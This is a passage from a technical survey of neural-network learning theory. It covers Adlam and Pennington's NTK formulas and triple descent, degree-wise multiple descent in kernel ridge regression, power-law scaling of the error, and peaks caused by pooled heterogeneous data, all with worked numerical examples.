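Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette also start from linear pencils but replace free probability with a matrix Dyson equation. This equation has the same form as the one for G, but its unknown is as large as the pencil. They therefore don't have to average within blocks, and the actual training inputs can stay in the formula. Free probability doesn't apply in their setting because it derives the limit from algebraic relations between idealised variables, and arbitrary fixed data need not satisfy any such relations.

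They therefore have to prove from scratch that the Dyson equation has a unique admissible solution and that the pencil's inverse approaches it. To do this, they add a small imaginary multiple of the identity to the pencil and later remove it. Removing it is valid only if a stability condition holds. No simple general test for this condition is known, so each new pencil needs its own proof.

They verify the condition for the test error of random features ridge regression. The formula has one unknown scalar, which is −s from the equations above with v = 0. They prove that repeated substitution always finds it. The theorem assumes that the features have mean zero and the feature matrices have bounded expected norm.

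Their theorem does not cover the NTK, but an extension looks feasible. Once the inputs are fixed, the reduced K₁ is no longer random, so it could enter the pencil as a constant block. The main work would be checking the stability condition for the new pencil.

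## What the NTK formulas predict, and the evidence for triple descent

When the network is much wider than n, the factor s in the NTK equations equals 1 and the equations have a closed-form solution. Adlam and Pennington write it in terms of two constants,

ρ = ζ(1 + v), ξ = λ + η + vη′

In this limit the kernel matrix, with the penalty included, is close to ρXXᵀ/d + (ξ − ρ)I, and the kernel between a new input and the training inputs is close to ρxᵀXᵀ/d. Dividing both by ρ gives

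f̂(x) ≈ xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ + dμI)⁻¹y, where μ = (ξ − ρ)/ρ

So an infinitely wide network trained in the NTK approximation predicts new labels like linear ridge regression with effective ridge μ. Unlike κ in the section on correlated inputs, μ is a penalty on the actual training data, so it acts as an explicit λ.

### The infinite-width curve

Let q = √((1 + φ + φμ)² − 4φ). With centring, the infinite-width formula is the sum of

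bias = r² [(φ − 1)q + φ(1 + φ)(1 + μ) + 1 − 3φ] / (2φq)

variance = σ² (1 + φ + φμ − q) / (2q)

The rest of this section uses r² = 1, as Adlam and Pennington do, so σ² = 1/SNR. Errors in the earlier tables with r² = 5 and σ² = 1 are five times as large for the same setting.

The formulas can be checked against a linear activation, for which ζ = η = η′ = 1. Without an explicit penalty, this gives μ = 0 and q = |1 − φ|, and the two terms reduce to the bias and variance of isotropic linear regression.

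For the centred ReLU with λ = 0, v = 1, φ = 1 and an SNR of 5, the constants are ρ = 0.5 and ξ = 0.841, so μ is about 0.68. This gives q = 1.79, a bias of 0.38 and a variance of 0.05. The excess error is about 0.43, whereas the error of ridgeless linear regression diverges at this φ.

The ridge isn't ideal. The best μ is 1/SNR, here 0.2, which would give an error of 0.36. Without an explicit penalty, μ is an average of the ridges that the two parts of the kernel would have on their own:

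μ = (μ₂ + vμ₁)/(1 + v), where μ₁ = (η′ − ζ)/ζ and μ₂ = (η − ζ)/ζ

For ReLU, μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0.36. The first-layer ridge μ₁ is always at least twice μ₂, because the Hermite polynomial of degree k contributes cₖ² to η but kcₖ² to η′. Training the first layer therefore regularises more strongly than training the output weights alone. The stronger regularisation helps when labels are noisy but hurts slightly in the example.

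### How fast the error falls with more data

When n is much larger than d, the d nonzero eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d are all close to n/d. A ridge of μ then shrinks each coefficient by a fraction of about μd/n, so that

excess error ≈ σ²d/n + μ²(d/n)²

The error falls as 1/n with noise and as 1/n² without it. In the ReLU example without noise, the error falls from about 0.005 at n = 10d to about 0.00005 at n = 100d. With an SNR of 5, the noise term adds 0.02 at n = 10d and 0.002 at n = 100d.

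Adlam and Pennington list the 1/n² rate among their main findings, but it holds only when the target is exactly linear and the labels have no noise. A ReLU teacher without label noise still has an SNR of only 2.75, so its learning curve falls only as 1/n.

The fast rate also depends on centring. At infinite width, the untrained network's output f₀ has a linear part with variance vζ and a nonlinear part with variance v(η − ζ). Without centring, training has to cancel f₀ at new inputs using only its values at the training inputs. The linear part behaves like an extra signal to learn and the nonlinear part like extra noise, in the training labels and the test labels alike. Write B for the bias per unit of signal variance and V for the variance per unit of noise. The uncentred terms in the printed formula then rearrange to

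added error = v[ζB + (η − ζ)(1 + V)]

In the example at φ = 1, this raises the error from 0.43 to 0.64. As n/d grows, B and V vanish but v(η − ζ) remains. So for ReLU with v = 1, the error of an infinitely wide uncentred network levels off at 0.09, even when the target is linear and noiseless.

A network of finite width has no such floor. If n is much larger than both N and d, the excess error for noisy labels is about σ²(N + d)/n, with or without centring. Least squares with N + d coefficients would give the same error, with d coefficients for the linear function of the input and N for the hidden units. Since f₀ is a combination of only N hidden units, that much data is enough to cancel it.

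When n is comparable to d and N, more data can also increase the test error. At low SNR, the learning curves that Adlam and Pennington plot for tanh have bumps near n = d and n = N, where random features regression has its peaks. Those two sample sizes differ only by a constant factor, so the bumps are unrelated to the two transitions in P, as Adlam and Pennington point out.

### The hump near N = n

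At the other extreme, N is much smaller than n, though Nd is still much larger than n. The formulas then reduce to those for the first-layer kernel alone. The prediction is again linear ridge regression, with μ = μ₁ if λ = 0, and v no longer appears.

The error does not change monotonically from one limit to the other as the width grows. The table gives the solution of the full equations for the centred ReLU with n = 3d, an SNR of 5 and no penalty. "Centred" in the column heads means with f₀ removed.

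| N/n | v = 1, centred | v = 0.1, centred | v = 0.01, centred | v = 1, not centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| 0.25 | 0.183 | 0.255 | 0.275 | 0.204 |
| 0.5 | 0.174 | 0.346 | 0.488 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.354 | 1.12 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 0.237 | 0.388 | 0.238 |
| ∞ | 0.117 | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.247 |

In each centred column the error rises from the narrow limit, reaches a maximum and then falls below its starting value.

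The second-layer kernel causes the rise. When N is well below n, K₂ has only N nonzero eigenvalues, which average about ηn/N and are much larger than the identity term of K₁. The fit therefore uses each hidden unit almost as an unpenalised regression feature. For a linear target, each extra feature adds little signal and fits some noise. As N approaches n, the test error of ridgeless random features regression diverges, but here the ridge from the first layer, v(η′ − ζ), keeps the error finite. Well beyond N = n, the individual features average out and K₂ approaches its infinite-width form.

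This also explains the effect of v. A smaller v means less ridge, so the maximum grows and moves towards N = n. At v = 1 it is a low hump well to the left of N = n, and at v = 0.01 it is a spike twelve times as high as the infinite-width error. Adlam and Pennington show the same growth for tanh and conclude that the second-layer kernel causes the non-monotonic error, which must be true if K₁ has already reached its infinite-width limit.

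As v → 0, the NTK's ridgeless error approaches that of random features above N = n, but not below it. Below N = n, the second-layer kernel can't fit all the labels, so when λ = 0 the first-layer kernel has to fit the rest, however small its weight. At N = n/2, the NTK's error in the table tends to about 0.52 as v → 0, whereas the random features model's error is 0.82.

The uncentred column has no hump, because the error from f₀ grows with width faster than the hump subsides. Training can cancel f₀ almost exactly in a narrow network, but not in an infinitely wide one. Someone who trained such networks without centring would see the error rise steadily with width in this range, and might wrongly blame overfitting.

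The hump also depends on the input dimension. With tanh at an SNR of 1, Adlam and Pennington find that the error peaks near d = n for very wide networks but not for narrow ones. In the formulas, this happens because μ is smaller for wide networks. With v = 1, μ is about 0.17 at infinite width and 0.26 in the narrow limit. At infinite width, the error is 0.99 at d = n, rises to 1.01 at d = 1.2n and falls to 0.98 at d = 2n. In the narrow limit, it rises from 0.82 at d = n to 0.89 at d = 2n.

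Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compared the two kernels in the same proportional limit using the Bayes free energy, which is minus the log probability that a Gaussian process with the given kernel assigns to the training labels. When n is much larger than every layer width, the free energy of the last-layer kernel diverges as the assumed noise goes to zero, while that of the full NTK can reach the lowest possible value. The last-layer kernel has too low a rank to account for the labels by itself, just as K₂ does below N = n. In their experiments, however, the last-layer kernel had the lower free energy after training. On nine standard regression data sets, neither kernel gave consistently better predictions. The free energy measures how well a kernel accounts for the training labels, so these results don't test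 the hump in test error.

### When a middle width is best

In the centred columns of the table, the infinitely wide network has the lowest error, but this need not be so in general. Adlam and Pennington point out that if the narrow limit has a lower error than infinite width, the best width must lie between the two transitions, since the error is high again near P = n. They describe the resulting conditions on the parameters as precise but unenlightening.

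With centring and λ = 0, the narrow and infinite-width limits are both linear ridge regressions on the same data, so the one whose effective ridge μ better suits the noise has the lower test error. The ideal μ is 1/SNR. The narrow limit has μ = μ₁ and the infinite-width limit has a smaller μ, so narrow networks have lower test error whenever 1/SNR is at least μ₁. For ReLU, this means an SNR of 1 or less.

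Adlam and Pennington illustrate the case with Gaussian inputs, label noise of variance 4 and an unusual activation, a smoothed staircase with steps at −1 and 1. If the target is linear with variance 1, the ideal μ is 4. For this activation μ₁ is about 3.95, close to the ideal, but with their v = 1/8 the infinite-width value is only about 0.64. At their ratio of n = 4d, the centred formulas give an error of 0.53 in the narrow limit and 0.87 at infinite width, compared with 1 for predicting zero. In their simulation, the error was lowest at a width between the two transitions. But an explicit penalty would give the wide network the same regularisation, so the example shows the effect of too little regularisation more than an advantage of narrow networks.

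### The triple-descent experiments

So far the formulas have produced one peak. Triple descent requires the same model to have another peak at the linear transition, where P is about n. As evidence for that peak, Adlam and Pennington plot two theoretical curves for φ = 2, an SNR of 1 and λ = 0.001. The curve for K₂ alone, which has only N fitted weights, peaks at P = n. The curve for the full NTK has a hump where P is of order n².

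Both features occur at the same width, N = n. In effect the two curves show one threshold in two models, and only the parameter count differs. The full kernel's peak at P = n would lie at a width of about n/d, which the proportional limit doesn't cover. Adlam and Pennington acknowledge that their results "do not prove this behavior exists for a single kernel", so the evidence for two peaks in one model is experimental.

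They ran three simulations, all with Gaussian inputs and v = 1/8:

| Method | n | d | Activation | Label noise variance | Runs | Width at which P = n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | 24,000 | 3,000 | erf | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Kernel regression | 24,000 | 6,000 | Smoothed staircase | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Kernel regression and gradient descent | 6,000 | 750 | ReLU | 0 | 20 | 8 |

In every case the average test error peaked near P = n and had a bump near the quadratic transition. When N was close to n, the simulated kernel errors agreed well with the formulas.

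The formulas also predict the error in the first simulation away from P = n. For a linear target with centring, the error is about 0.0024 in the narrow limit, 0.017 at N = n/2, 0.012 at N = n and 0.0003 at infinite width. The second peak is about seven times as high as the valley before it, and the final descent goes well below that valley. Without centring, the infinite-width error is about 0.006, nearly all of it due to f₀. This is higher than the valley, so the third descent reaches a new low only when f₀ has been removed. The difference matches the marked gap that Adlam and Pennington observed between centred and uncentred fits at large widths.

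The theory does not cover the first peak, at four to eight hidden units. The peak appeared in all three simulations, which is good evidence that it exists for the full kernel, since the simulations use that kernel and not its linear replacement.

The third simulation is the only one that trained a network by gradient descent. Its error curve had both peaks, like the kernel's, although the two curves differed visibly at smaller widths and converged at large ones. They differed because the kernel changes during training (see the next sections). This single configuration, with a noiseless target, shows that triple descent can occur in a trained network but provides little evidence of how common it is. The choice of v = 1/8 also matters, because the second peak is much lower at v = 1, at least in the ReLU example above. Adlam and Pennington only conjecture that similar behaviour exists for other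 architectures and data.

### What is known near P = n

Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, supply most of the theory just above the linear transition. They fit only the Nd first-layer weights, so their kernel is K₁. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere, and n can range from order d to a fixed power of d, except close to d², d³ and so on.

Their first result is that if Nd exceeds n by a factor of a suitable power of log(Nd), then with high probability the model can fit any labels exactly. Counting parameters therefore predicts the interpolation threshold correctly, up to the logarithmic factor. The earlier result they consider comparable required N ≥ 2d. For n = 24,000 and d = 3,000, that means 6,000 hidden units, whereas counting parameters gives about n/d = 8.

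The proof shows that the random kernel matrix is close to its infinite-width version. For n well below d², its smallest eigenvalue is therefore at least about η′ − ζ (with the output weights scaled out), which is the identity term that Adlam and Pennington found for K₁. In *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) proved that the smallest NTK eigenvalue of a deep network also stays well above zero once P is of order n, again up to logarithms. Such a network can have as few as about √n neurons.

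The second result of Montanari and Zhong is about test error. Under the same condition, the error of the minimum-norm fit differs from that of the infinite-width kernel by at most about √(n/(Nd)) times the variance of the labels, again up to logarithms. For a linear target and n well below d², the infinite-width error is in turn that of linear ridge regression with effective ridge

(λ + η′ − ζ)/ζ

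At λ = 0 this is μ₁, so it agrees with the narrow limit of the NTK formulas and equals 1 for ReLU. Montanari and Zhong prove that the first-layer kernel's error has settled at its final value once the width is some way past the linear transition. Adlam and Pennington start from that value and add the effect of K₂.

Their simulations suggest that the logarithmic factor is an artifact of the proof. With n = 4,000, d = 500 and widths from 10 to 1,000, the errors of the first-layer kernel closely matched those of linear ridge regression with the predicted penalty. The narrowest network has only 1.25 parameters per sample.

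The peak appears in another of their simulations, with d = 20, a ReLU activation and a target that mixes terms of degree one, two and four. As Nd passed n, the training error dropped sharply to zero and the test error became so large that they cut off the plot at 2. Beyond the threshold, the test error fell quickly to its infinite-width value at all three sample sizes they examined. It also fell when they increased n with Nd fixed, so parameters and samples play nearly symmetric roles. Their theorem does not cover the peak because it requires Nd to be larger than n by the logarithmic factor.

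Montanari and Zhong add that training the second layer as well would leave their results essentially unchanged, because its N weights are negligible in number next to the first layer's Nd. This can't be right for the NTK as Adlam and Pennington scale it when the width is comparable to n. In the table above, the full kernel's error at N = n is a third higher than at infinite width when v = 1, and twelve times as high when v = 0.01. The number of weights is misleading because the prediction is much more sensitive to each second-layer weight than to each first-layer weight.

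The remaining question is the height and shape of the peak. In 2021, *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* noted that the double descent of the NTK model was still hard to characterise. The closest result since then is the eigenvalue distribution that Benigni and Paquette found in 2025 for n proportional to Nd and N proportional to d.

If all output weights have size 1, their theorem gives this distribution explicitly, and the formula implies that it has no mass below

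β²(1 − √(n/(Nd)))² for n < Nd

where β² is the mean square of σ′(z) after subtracting its mean and its linear part. At n = Nd the eigenvalues reach down to zero, as they do in linear regression at n = d. This is a convincing reason to expect a peak there. The theorem needs σ′ to change gradually, so it does not cover ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

The eigenvalue distribution isn't enough to calculate the test error, partly because it leaves out the eigenvalues that matter most for a linear target. The average slope of the activation adds a multiple of XXᵀ/d to the kernel. This is the part that learns linear functions, but its rank is d, which is only of order √n here, so it doesn't affect the distribution of the n eigenvalues. Benigni and Paquette mention these outlying eigenvalues but leave them for other work. *Hadamard product of independent random sample covariance matrices with correlation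 structure* (2026) studies entrywise products further, for a simpler matrix than the NTK.

The formulas' scaling also doesn't match the triple-descent experiments. The formulas assume that the width N is proportional to d, which is a poor description of a width of 8 with d = 3,000. A limit with N fixed and n proportional to d, where P is also of order n, would describe the first peak better. None of the works discussed here gives a formula for the test error in that limit.

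For some networks with fully trained weights, the threshold is better understood than for the NTK. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) treats two-layer networks with a quadratic activation, where the output depends on the weights only through a d × d matrix. It derives the sample size beyond which no exact fit exists, which approaches d²/4 for very noisy labels. It also derives the height of the cusp in the test error at that sample size, which is finite. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) also derives an interpolation threshold for this kind of network when it is trained by gradient flow. These models and their fits differ from the NTK's, so their cusps don't give the height of the NTK's first peak.

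The November 2026 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* lists linear regression, random features and kernel methods among the models whose interpolation peak has been described rigorously, and presents the general theory as incomplete. The full two-layer NTK is understood less completely than those models but better than the general case. There is a formula for its second peak, but for its first peak there are only simulations, a proof of where exact fits begin, and an eigenvalue distribution.

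## Larger samples and structured data

The formulas for random features and the NTK assume that n grows in proportion to d, and in that limit the fitted model learns only the linear part of its target. In many data sets, n is much larger than d. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so n is about 77 times d, though still well below the roughly 307,000 coefficients of a quadratic function of the pixels. Real inputs are also far from isotropic. The larger sample size and the anisotropy both change how the error depends on n.

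### How many samples each degree needs

Suppose each input consists of d independent coin flips with values ±1, and the kernel depends only on ρ = ⟨x, x′⟩/d:

K(x, x′) = γ₁ρ + γ₂ρ² + γ₃ρ³ + …

The infinite-width kernels from earlier sections have this form. Products of k different coordinates, such as x₁x₂ for k = 2, have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. The number of such products is

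d_k = d(d − 1)…(d − k + 1)/k!

or about d^k/k! for large d. If we expand ρᵏ, each of these products gets an equal share, apart from terms that vanish for large d. The kernel therefore acts like a list of features in which each product of degree k has variance γ_k/d_k. These variances are the kernel's eigenvalues. For inputs on a sphere and a kernel that stays the same when both inputs rotate together, polynomials called spherical harmonics replace the products, and the counts agree to leading order.

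The fit learns an eigenfunction of the kernel once n times its eigenvalue is well above the ridge. Every degree k with d_k much larger than n adds γ_k to the diagonal of K(X, X) and almost nothing to the other entries, as the quadratic part does when n is proportional to d, so the ridge stays of order 1. Learning the degree-k part of the target therefore takes on the order of d_k samples.

For d = 100, there are 100 linear functions, 4,950 quadratic ones and 161,700 cubic ones. With 10,000 samples and the kernel exp(ρ), a ridgeless fit to noiseless labels misses almost none of the linear part, about 9% of the quadratic part and about 94% of the cubic part.

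In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved the general rule that kernel methods can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ when n lies between d^(ℓ+δ) and d^(ℓ+1−δ) for a small δ > 0. Kernel ridge regression reaches this bound, and its error is lowest as the penalty goes to zero. They also studied networks of fixed width N with infinite n. When N is in the same range, random features fit a polynomial of degree ℓ, and the NTK fits one of degree ℓ + 1 because its first layer has Nd weights.

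### A possible peak at every degree

When n is comparable to d_k, the fit has already learned the lower degrees, and the higher ones act as a ridge. What remains is a linear regression on d_k uncorrelated features with the effective ridge

μ_k = (λ + γ_{k+1} + γ_{k+2} + …)/γ_k

The infinite-width NTK formulas give its error if we set φ = d_k/n and μ = μ_k. As before, let B be the bias per unit of signal variance and V the variance per unit of noise. If the degree-k part of the target has variance F_k² and all higher parts together have variance F_{>k}², then

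excess error → F_k²B + (σ² + F_{>k}²)V + F_{>k}²

*Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* (Misiakiewicz, 2022) proves this limit for inputs on the sphere and for coin-flip inputs. *Sharp Asymptotics of Kernel Ridge Regression Beyond the Linear Regime* (Hu and Lu, 2022) also treats these sample sizes. *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent formula on the sphere and extends it to convolutional kernels.

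The hard step is to show that the eigenvalues of the degree-k part follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, because its features (x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and so on when k = 2) are uncorrelated but not independent. Misiakiewicz's proof works because each feature depends on only k coordinates, so most pairs of features share no coordinates.

Since the unlearned part of the target acts as noise, a peak can appear even with noiseless labels. Misiakiewicz and Xiao and colleagues place the peak in the variance at n = d_k. This is accurate when μ_k is small, but maximising V gives

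n = (1 + μ_k)d_k, V = ½(√(1 + 1/μ_k) − 1)

The SNR at degree k is F_k²/(σ² + F_{>k}²). If it is below 1/(1 + 2μ_k), the total error starts to rise as n enters the range of order d_k. At a higher SNR, the error can still fall before rising if μ_k is small.

The table gives the values for the kernel exp(ρ), for which γ_k = 1/k!, with d = 100 and λ = 0.

| Degree k | Number of functions d_k | Eigenvalue of each | μ_k | Largest V |
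|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.0001 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.000001 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The variance peaks grow with the degree because less and less of the kernel is left to act as a ridge.

In one example, the target has variance 1 in each of the first three degrees and the label noise has variance 4. Predicting zero gives an excess error of 3. As d goes to infinity, the excess error tends to 2 between the linear and quadratic ranges and to 1 between the quadratic and cubic ranges. At d = 100 the ranges overlap, and we can add up the contributions of the separate degrees, as Xiao and colleagues do. The error peaks at 3.9 near n = 140, falls to 2.85 near n = 1,300, rises to 3.4 near n = 6,000, falls to 2.0 near n = 50,000 and rises to 2.5 near n = 190,000. Label noise causes another peak of about 2.9 near n = 5 million, although the target has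 no quartic part. As in linear regression, a well-tuned penalty removes these peaks.

The first evidence for multiple peaks came from an upper bound. Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants and Restricted Lower Isometry*, showed that for n between d^k and d^(k+1), the variance of the ridgeless fit is at most a constant times

d^k/n + n/d^(k+1)

In terms of the exact formula, the first term is noise that the fit picks up through the degree-k functions it has already learned, and the second is noise that enters through degree k + 1. The bound is smallest at n = d^(k+1/2). In their simulations with n = 5,000 and varying d, the variance had several peaks at the predicted dimensions. An upper bound can't prove that the error rises, and they left the matching lower bound open. Their assumptions are weaker in one respect, because they only require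 the coordinates to be independent with light tails, but they assume a target so smooth that the bias also vanishes between the peaks.

Xiao and colleagues tested their formula on convolutional kernels with inputs made of six patches of 14 coordinates each. Averages over 50 runs agreed with the theory even at this small size. The error fell steadily when the kernel gave successive degrees similar weight, but it had several peaks when the weights dropped sharply from one degree to the next, which leaves little ridge regularization.

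The theorems assume that the target's coefficients from degree k upwards are random with no preferred direction. Misiakiewicz explains that a proof for one fixed target would need much finer control of the random matrix, and leaves this to future work.

### Finite width and the quadratic range

Hu and colleagues prove a theorem for random features in which n and N can grow as different powers of d. The smaller of the two determines which degrees the model learns. If N is much smaller than n, the error is that of the best predictor that can be built from the N features. The peak at N = n can appear at every scale.

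For n of order d², the k = 2 formula also covers the infinitely wide NTK, whose weights are γ_k = (1 + vk)cₖ². For ReLU with v = 1, μ₂ is 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the random features kernel alone. The largest V is 0.41 for the NTK and 0.92 for random features, so most of the ridge again comes from the first-layer kernel. Neither ReLU kernel ever learns a cubic function, because γ₃ is zero. The theorems assume a positive weight at the degree in question, so they don't cover this case.

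Benigni and Paquette find a similar split at the NTK's linear transition, where N is of order d and n is of order d². The linear part of the activation's slope, which makes the kernel quadratic in the inputs, gives the eigenvalues a distinctive structure, while all the higher parts together act like independent noise.

### Formulas without a fixed ratio of n to d

In the equation for the effective ridge κ, the dimension appears only as the number of terms in a sum over eigenvalues, so the equation still makes sense for infinitely many features if their eigenvalues have a finite sum. In *Dimension free ridge regression*, Cheng and Montanari proved error bounds for ridge regression that depend on the eigenvalues rather than on a fixed ratio of n to d.

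Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz did the same for random features in 2024. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, restate their theorem. If s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel and we divide the penalty by n, as in the section on correlated inputs, their two equations combine into

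λ = κ(1 − S/n)(1 − S/N), where S = Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ)

The first factor accounts for the finite sample and the second for the finite width. As λ goes to 0, S approaches the smaller of n and N, so the model effectively learns that many directions. This explains why the smaller of n and N determines the degree in Hu and colleagues' theorem.

The theorem bounds the relative difference between the true error and the formula. Unless the penalty is very small, the bound is about 1/√n + 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors. Because the bound is relative, the formula stays accurate as the error goes to zero, so we can use it to find how fast the error shrinks. The proof assumes that quadratic functions of the features stay close to their means. Wu and colleagues report that the formula remains accurate in experiments that go well beyond this assumption, including some on real data.

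### A power law for the error

Suppose that sⱼ = j^(−α) with α > 1, that the target has variance j^(−1−t) along eigenfunction j for some t > 0, and that the width is infinite. Let k = κ^(−1/α), the index at which the eigenvalue equals κ. The fit keeps a fraction

sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ) = 1/(1 + (j/k)^α)

of the signal along eigenfunction j, which is close to 1 for j well below k and close to 0 for j well above it. Replacing the sums by integrals gives

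- S ≈ ck, with c = (π/α)/sin(π/α),
- a missed signal M of order k^(−t), if t < 2α,
- u ≈ (1 − 1/α)ck/n.

Here u is the same feedback factor as in the relation E = M + σ² + uE from the section on correlated inputs. Solving that relation, the excess error is (M + uσ²)/(1 − u). When k is much smaller than n, this is of order

k^(−t) + σ²k/n

A larger k misses less signal but fits more noise. The best choice is k of order n^(1/(1+t)), which gives

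excess error of order n^(−t/(1+t))

For t = 1, the error falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. If t exceeds 2α, the slight shrinkage along the first few eigenfunctions dominates M, and 2α replaces t in the exponent. This agrees with the rate Defilippis and colleagues derived.

The ridgeless fit behaves very differently. Setting λ = 0 in the formula gives S = n, so u = 1 − 1/α for every large n, and the excess error approaches

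σ²(α − 1)

With noisy labels, the error of the minimum-norm fit therefore levels off as we add data, at σ² when α = 2. This is the tempered overfitting that Nikolaou described, and it agrees with Bartlett and colleagues' finding that power-law decay is too fast for benign overfitting. Without noise, the error of the same fit falls like n^(−t), faster than the best rate with noise.

The width N can grow more slowly than the sample size n. When t is at most α, the fit reaches the best rate with N of order n^(1/(1+t)), or about one random feature for each direction it learns. With t = 1, that is on the order of √n hidden units.

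Wu and colleagues use these formulas to study a student model trained only on a teacher's labels for fresh inputs, where both models are random features regressions. The student can't have a better exponent than an optimally tuned teacher. But if the teacher's penalty is so small that its error stays near a positive constant, a student with a suitable penalty, enough inputs and enough features filters out most of the noise that the teacher fitted, and for t up to 2α it reaches the best possible rate. In their simulations, including some on MNIST, the student's error follows the formula closely. The theorem for the student has only an absolute error bound, so it supports the scaling law in fewer cases than the theorem for the teacher.

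These results assume a power law for the kernel's eigenvalues. In *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) instead assume one for the data. Their inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates whose variances are proportional to j^(−α) and sum to 1. Up to constants, the eigenvalue for a product of coordinates is the product of their variances. For α > 1, the kernel's eigenvalues follow a power law with the same exponent α. For isotropic inputs, the eigenvalues form separate groups of about d^k values near d^(−k), which produces the steps and peaks described above. For any α > 0, only finitely many gaps between the groups remain, and for α > 1/2 there are none. The peaks should then blur together, although Wortsman and Loureiro do not study this.

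For α below 1, they find that the sample size needed depends on an effective dimension, the sum of the variances divided by the largest one. This dimension grows only like d^(1−α), and is about 19 for d = 100 and α = 1/2. However, power-law data make functions of the leading coordinates easier to learn and functions of the last ones harder. In this example, the eigenvalue for x₁x₂ is about 20 times as large as with isotropic inputs, while the one for x₉₉x₁₀₀ is about 3.5 times smaller.

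### Pooled data from several sources

In all of these models, every sample comes from the same distribution. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob, 2026) pools samples from sources of different scale and finds that each source can add a peak. The model is random features regression with a linear activation. Source 1 supplies n₁ inputs with covariance C, and source 2 supplies n₂ inputs with covariance εC, where ε is small. Both sources have noiseless labels ⟨β, x⟩ with the same β. The dimension d exceeds the total number of samples, n = n₁ + n₂.

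Let η_N be the test error on source 1 that N such features would have with unlimited data. For inputs of variance 1 in every direction and ‖β‖ = 1, this is 1 − N/d. In general, when β has equal components along all eigenvectors of C, it is κN/d, where κ solves Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + κ) = N for the eigenvalues sⱼ of C. As λ and then ε go to zero, the error on source 1 approaches

- η_N n₁/(n₁ − N) for N < n₁,
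- η_N n₂N/((N − n₁)(n − N)) for n₁ < N < n,
- η_n N/(N − n) for N > n, where η_n is the value of η_N at N = n and stays fixed as the width grows.

The error diverges at N = n for every ε. At N = n₁, the peak is finite for positive ε and has height about ½η_{n₁}√(n₁/(n₂ε)). The error on source 2 is always ε times the error on source 1.

Source 2 is ordinary data with a small weight, which helps explain the formula. Its inputs and labels are like those of source 1 multiplied by √ε, so each of its squared errors counts only ε times as much. When N < n₁, the model can't fit source 1 exactly and source 2 has almost no effect, so the first line is the earlier random features formula for N < n, with n₁ in place of n. When N is between n₁ and n, the model fits source 1 exactly, and its remaining degrees of freedom go toward fitting source 2. When N > n, it fits both sources exactly, so the weighting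 of the sources no longer matters and the formula doesn't depend on n₁.

For example, let n₁ = 250, n₂ = 750, d = 2,000 and ε = 0.001, with the jth eigenvalue of C proportional to 1/j. As a share of the signal variance, the error on source 1 falls to 0.81 near N = 45, rises to about 4.0 at N = 250 and falls back to 0.81 near N = 590. It then diverges at N = 1,000 and falls to 0.31 at N = 2,000 and 0.15 at infinite width.

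The first of these three descents requires n₁ to exceed the effective rank R₀ = (Σⱼ sⱼ)²/Σⱼ sⱼ² from the section on correlated inputs. Here R₀ is about 41. For isotropic inputs R₀ equals d, so the condition fails whenever d exceeds n. The error then rises from the start, but the two peaks remain.

With K sources of increasingly separate scales, the same argument gives K peaks, at N = n₁, n₁ + n₂ and so on up to n. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob simulated four isotropic sources with 50, 100, 200 and 250 samples and variances of 1, 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. The error peaked near widths of 50, 150, 350 and 600, as predicted.

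They also tested real images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 500 training samples and n₁ equal to 125, 250 or 375. To create the second source, they multiplied a separate set of images by √ε, with ε = 10⁻³ for MNIST and 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR-10. In every case, one peak appeared near N = n₁ and the other at N = 500. They then ran a test with 300 samples in which the two sources' eigenvalues decayed at different rates. They created one of these sources by transforming the images nonlinearly, and again found peaks near n₁ and n. The two-source theorem for proportional covariances does not cover that case.

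These tests show that the inputs need not be Gaussian, but the researchers generated the labels from a random linear function and constructed the difference between the sources. It is still an open question whether naturally pooled data produce such peaks. The paper's motivating example, two hospitals that record the same features in different units, doesn't quite fit the two-source formula. Changing the units would change β but not the labels, whereas the formula requires the labels to shrink along with the inputs. If they do shrink, dividing each source's inputs and labels by its scale gives all samples equal weight and removes the extra peak.

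Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob also warn that larger models may widen the gap in error between groups of people. In the two-source model, the ratio of the groups' errors is ε at every width. The ratio of their signal variances is also ε, so both groups have the same error relative to their own signal.

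## From fixed kernels to trained networks

The NTK formulas describe a network's linear approximation around its starting weights. Training the actual network changes the weights, and therefore the gradients that serve as features. The formulas still apply if these features barely change, but if they change a lot, the network may learn functions that no fixed kernel could learn from the same number of samples.

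### When the kernel stays put

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when a model and its linear approximation stay close throughout training. Their condition for lazy training compares how far the weights must move with how quickly the gradients change.

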